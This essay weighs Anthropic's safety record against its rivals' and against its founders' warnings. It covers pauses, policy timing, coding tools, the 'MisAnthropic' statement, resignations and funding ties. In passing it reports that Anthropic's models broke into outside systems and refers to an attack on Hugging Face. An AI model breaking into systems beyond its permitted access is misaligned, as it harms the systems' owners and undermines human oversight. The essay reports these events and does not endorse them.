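- **Legal exposure.** California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to NPR's coverage. A company in that position has to show that it is fixing the problem, even if its managers have no fear of catastrophe.
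- **Finances.** OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in 2026. New investors want growth, but they also dislike scandals. Google has large profits from other businesses and doesn't need a share sale to pay for its models.
- **Control.** Hassabis runs a laboratory inside a much larger company. He may be as frightened as Amodei and have less power to delay a product.

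Anthropic's summer pauses are therefore weak evidence of what its founders believe. Suppose that 95% of companies run by frightened people would pause after such a break-in, and that 80% of ordinary companies would too. A pause would then multiply the odds that frightened people run Anthropic by only about 1.2 (95 ÷ 80), which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows that conduct is informative only when the two kinds of company would usually choose differently.

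Altman's words also sound much like Amodei's. NPR quoted him describing a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and asking for more caution. In the summer of 2026, the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for a slower pace. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no sign of support from Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, or from their companies. Google DeepMind did support Amodei's call in September, and then kept releasing models.

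OpenAI told reporters that it had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). No agreement to pause has become public. If the companies had all agreed to one and one company had then broken it, outsiders would have learned a lot about which leaders meant what they said.

The most useful difference between the companies' decisions is what prompted them. OpenAI's pauses followed specific failures, while Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November pretraining delay. If he is right, Anthropic acted earlier than liability alone would require. But the company had recently had a scare, when its models broke into outside systems only months before the delay.

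### Did rivals follow Anthropic's lead?

Anthropic's "race to the top" theory predicts that rivals will copy its safety practices. Some clearly adopted similar ones later, but that doesn't show that Anthropic was the cause. The table compares dates for two policies and one product. It includes the product because critics say Anthropic also pushed rivals to build more capable models.

| Anthropic's step | OpenAI's version | Google's version |
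|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, 19 September 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 18 December 2023 (90 days later) | Frontier Safety Framework, 17 May 2024 (241 days later) |
| Exception in the policy for careless rivals, 15 October 2024 | 15 April 2025 (182 days later) | 4 February 2025 (112 days later) |
| Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer, 24 February 2025 | Codex CLI, 16 April 2025 (51 days later) | Gemini CLI, 25 June 2025 (121 days later) |

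The order in which companies adopted scaling policies fits Anthropic's theory. OpenAI and Google both tied dangerous abilities to required safeguards after Anthropic had done so. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Britain requested them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and Anthropic described its own in response. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Google published its framework four days before that summit began, so the summit explains the timing better than Anthropic's example, which was by then eight months old.

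Anthropic can answer that it influenced what the governments asked for. It had a working policy to show them, and officials find it easier to demand something one company already does. This is plausible, and influence through governments would still count, though some of the credit would then belong to METR, which developed the idea behind the policy.

Rivals also loosened their policies, but Anthropic did so first. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a careless competitor crossed a danger threshold. Within six months, Google wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. If Anthropic deserves credit for introducing the policies first, it also deserves some blame for introducing the exceptions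 first. Google may also have influenced Anthropic, since it was already describing certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in February 2025, a year before Anthropic divided its own policy into things it would do alone and things it recommended to everyone.

Embedded evaluators are better evidence of Anthropic's influence because its rivals responded so quickly. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September 2026, and Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, as Amodei pointed out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps. Anthropic's main rivals also signed this voluntary agreement. They were responding directly to Anthropic's proposal, although public alarm after Coxon's resignation also pushed them. Pledging to host outside evaluators is much easier than doing it, so the best measure of Anthropic's influence will be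 whether OpenAI and Google give evaluators the access that METR has.

Amodei's own evidence is that rivals respond when recruits cite a practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz liked the method but worried that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. Others could check the claim if Anthropic listed a few of these practices and when it and its rivals adopted them.

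### Did Anthropic speed up AI that writes code?

Critics argue that rivals copied Anthropic's products as well as its precautions. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that some of them thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Coding ability matters here because AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, so a model that writes and tests software can help build its successor.

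Anthropic presents Claude's role in its own development as a strength. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. METR attributed most of Anthropic's own speed-up to AI.

The dates in the table support the charge about as well as they support the race to the top. OpenAI and Google each matched Claude Code in roughly half the time they had taken to match the scaling policy. That makes commercial sense, since a rival's popular product threatens sales immediately. But the comparison is only suggestive because it covers one product and one policy. Companies may also have been working on any of these projects before Anthropic announced its own.

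Anthropic also didn't invent AI coding. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, launched in 2021 with a model from OpenAI, when Anthropic had just been founded. Somebody would have built tools like Claude Code eventually, so the harm depends on how much sooner they arrived because of Anthropic.

Suppose that such tools double the pace of AI research, and that Anthropic brought them into use across the industry four months early. In those four months, the industry would make as much progress as it previously made in eight. Without Anthropic, it would need six months to get that far, four at the old pace and two at the new one, so every later milestone would arrive two months sooner because of Anthropic. If Anthropic then delayed its own models by six weeks, it would offset most of that speedup for those models but none of it for its rivals' models. The four-month figure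 is invented. Nobody knows the real one, and it could be close to zero. The example shows why a company's own restraint may not undo its effect on everyone else.

A defender could reply that Amodei never promised to avoid this. In his answer to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote that many of the things Calvin criticised were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change", and said he had repeatedly learned that the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier. But the dates suggest that rivals respond to Anthropic's products at least as quickly as to its policies.

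### The "MisAnthropic" statement

The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Amodei signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *MisAnthropic*, a statement against the company. At least 80 people had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

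The statement, only a few sentences long, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control "yet races to build it first". ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that the statement also accuses the company of using its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that benefit only itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) noted that the statement is a charge about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models, and makes no concrete request of investors.

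The signatories had very different reasons to dislike Anthropic.

| Group | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| People who want AI development to slow down or stop | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Restraint on every laboratory |
| People who want faster development | Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos; George Hotz | Fewer rules, such as those Anthropic supports |
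| People from other AI companies | Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI; Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face | Possible commercial rivalry |
| Authors | Joanne Harris; Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild | The use of books to train models |
| Academics | Economist Oliver Hart; psychologist Steven Pinker; computer scientist Judea Pearl | No obvious commercial interest |

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members agree on almost nothing except that Anthropic's conduct contradicts what it says. Their disagreements make a single hidden motive unlikely. But the 80 signatures aren't independent evidence, since the signatories mostly relied on the same public facts. Some of their complaints also conflict. The blog that suggested boycotting Anthropic for partly supporting SB 1047 put Hendrycks on the same list of targets, and his organisation now criticises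 Anthropic for resisting that bill.

The charge that Anthropic is racing towards self-improving AI has the strongest evidence, which comes from METR's findings and the prospectus. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about such AI in public but push ahead "in private" and boast about it to investors. He is right that they push ahead and boast to investors, but they don't do so in private, because anyone can read the prospectus.

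Anthropic did weaken its commitments, but the claim that it did so quietly is mostly wrong. It announced the end of its unilateral pause commitment and explained the decision at length. "Quietly" better describes smaller changes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic removed its promise to keep enough money for a pause and did not announce the change.

The Center for AI Safety's statement goes too far on lobbying. It says that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act, and privately favoured federal rules that override state ones. Exame found a more complicated record. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without formally supporting it. In 2025 it backed SB 53, which places duties on Anthropic itself. The leaked draft bill supports the charge about overriding state rules, though Anthropic's head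 of federal affairs told critics, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, that the company wants any override to be "narrow, even scalpel-like".

The researcher Nathan Lambert, no admirer of Anthropic, thought the statement too strong. Dossier's hostile reply, *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, accused the organisations behind it of wanting power over AI for themselves, through chip monitoring and limits on research. Some of them do want governments to have such powers, but that doesn't affect whether their description of Anthropic is accurate.

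Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. At the opening bell the next day, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who defended the race to the top and said Anthropic remained true to its vision. Neither reply addresses the accusations about lobbying or weakened commitments.

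### The people who left

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, and more than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. Two current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, though he thought the danger from current models was low.

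City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's reply that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. That may well be true, but Coxon's main point was about where the race leads, and he didn't claim to have caught the company breaking its rules. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with Sacks. His account is therefore good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe and why they keep going, but it is less useful for judging whether the company's precautions fail today.

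Safety staff also left OpenAI that autumn. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned and said the industry wasn't nearly careful enough. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, as Mowshowitz recounted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thought Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, but that many of its staff believed they would muddle through because they were more competent than their rivals.

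Resignation counts would be a poor way to compare the two companies, because a laboratory that hires many people who are frightened of AI will lose more of them in protest, even if it behaves better. Anthropic recruited its early staff largely from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

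Money may change the culture further. NPR put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people, although senior staff surely own much more than most. If the most worried people leave and those who stay have a fortune in shares, the company could become less cautious even if none of its leaders change their minds. Former employees told NDTV's columnist that the internal view on existential risk was already hard to contradict. That suggests fear of existential risk is widespread inside Anthropic, but also that staff may seldom question whether Anthropic should be the one to build the technology.

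### Do the critics depend on Anthropic's money?

Sacks and his supporters suspect that the alarm about AI comes from a network that Anthropic's own backers fund. Amuse on X, which makes the fullest case, notes that people from three advocacy groups shared Coxon's posts within about 15 minutes, and that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn supports several such groups. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. In 2025, the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, where Calvin is general counsel, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which had received another $505,000 the year before.

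The claim that critics depend on the founders' money therefore misdescribes this evidence. Tallinn is an early investor, not a founder, and, as the newsletter concedes, nothing shows that he told anyone what to post. Calvin has also criticised Anthropic harshly, which makes it less likely that Tallinn's grants to Encode AI were meant to protect his investment.

Sacks could reply that loud warnings help Anthropic even when they attack it, because they create demand for the regulation it wants. That fits September reasonably well, since Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. It fits November badly, because on the day before a record share sale a coalition told investors that Anthropic was unsafe, which did not obviously help the company.

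A stronger concern is that money keeps critics silent. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations privately agreed with the *MisAnthropic* statement but didn't sign it because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. He didn't name them, and he has an interest in making his coalition look larger than it was. But the incentive to stay silent is real and growing. The seven founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, worth about $129 billion at the first day's closing price. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive about $1.3 billion, more than 250 times the grants that Amuse on X lists.

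Many employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches such gifts. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) observed that the listing made many effective altruists rich. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good, already funds much work on AI risk. An organisation that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be polite to Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to be. Critics could address the suspicion by naming their funders, and Anthropic's founders could hand their gifts to independent trustees who don't know which applicants have criticised the company.
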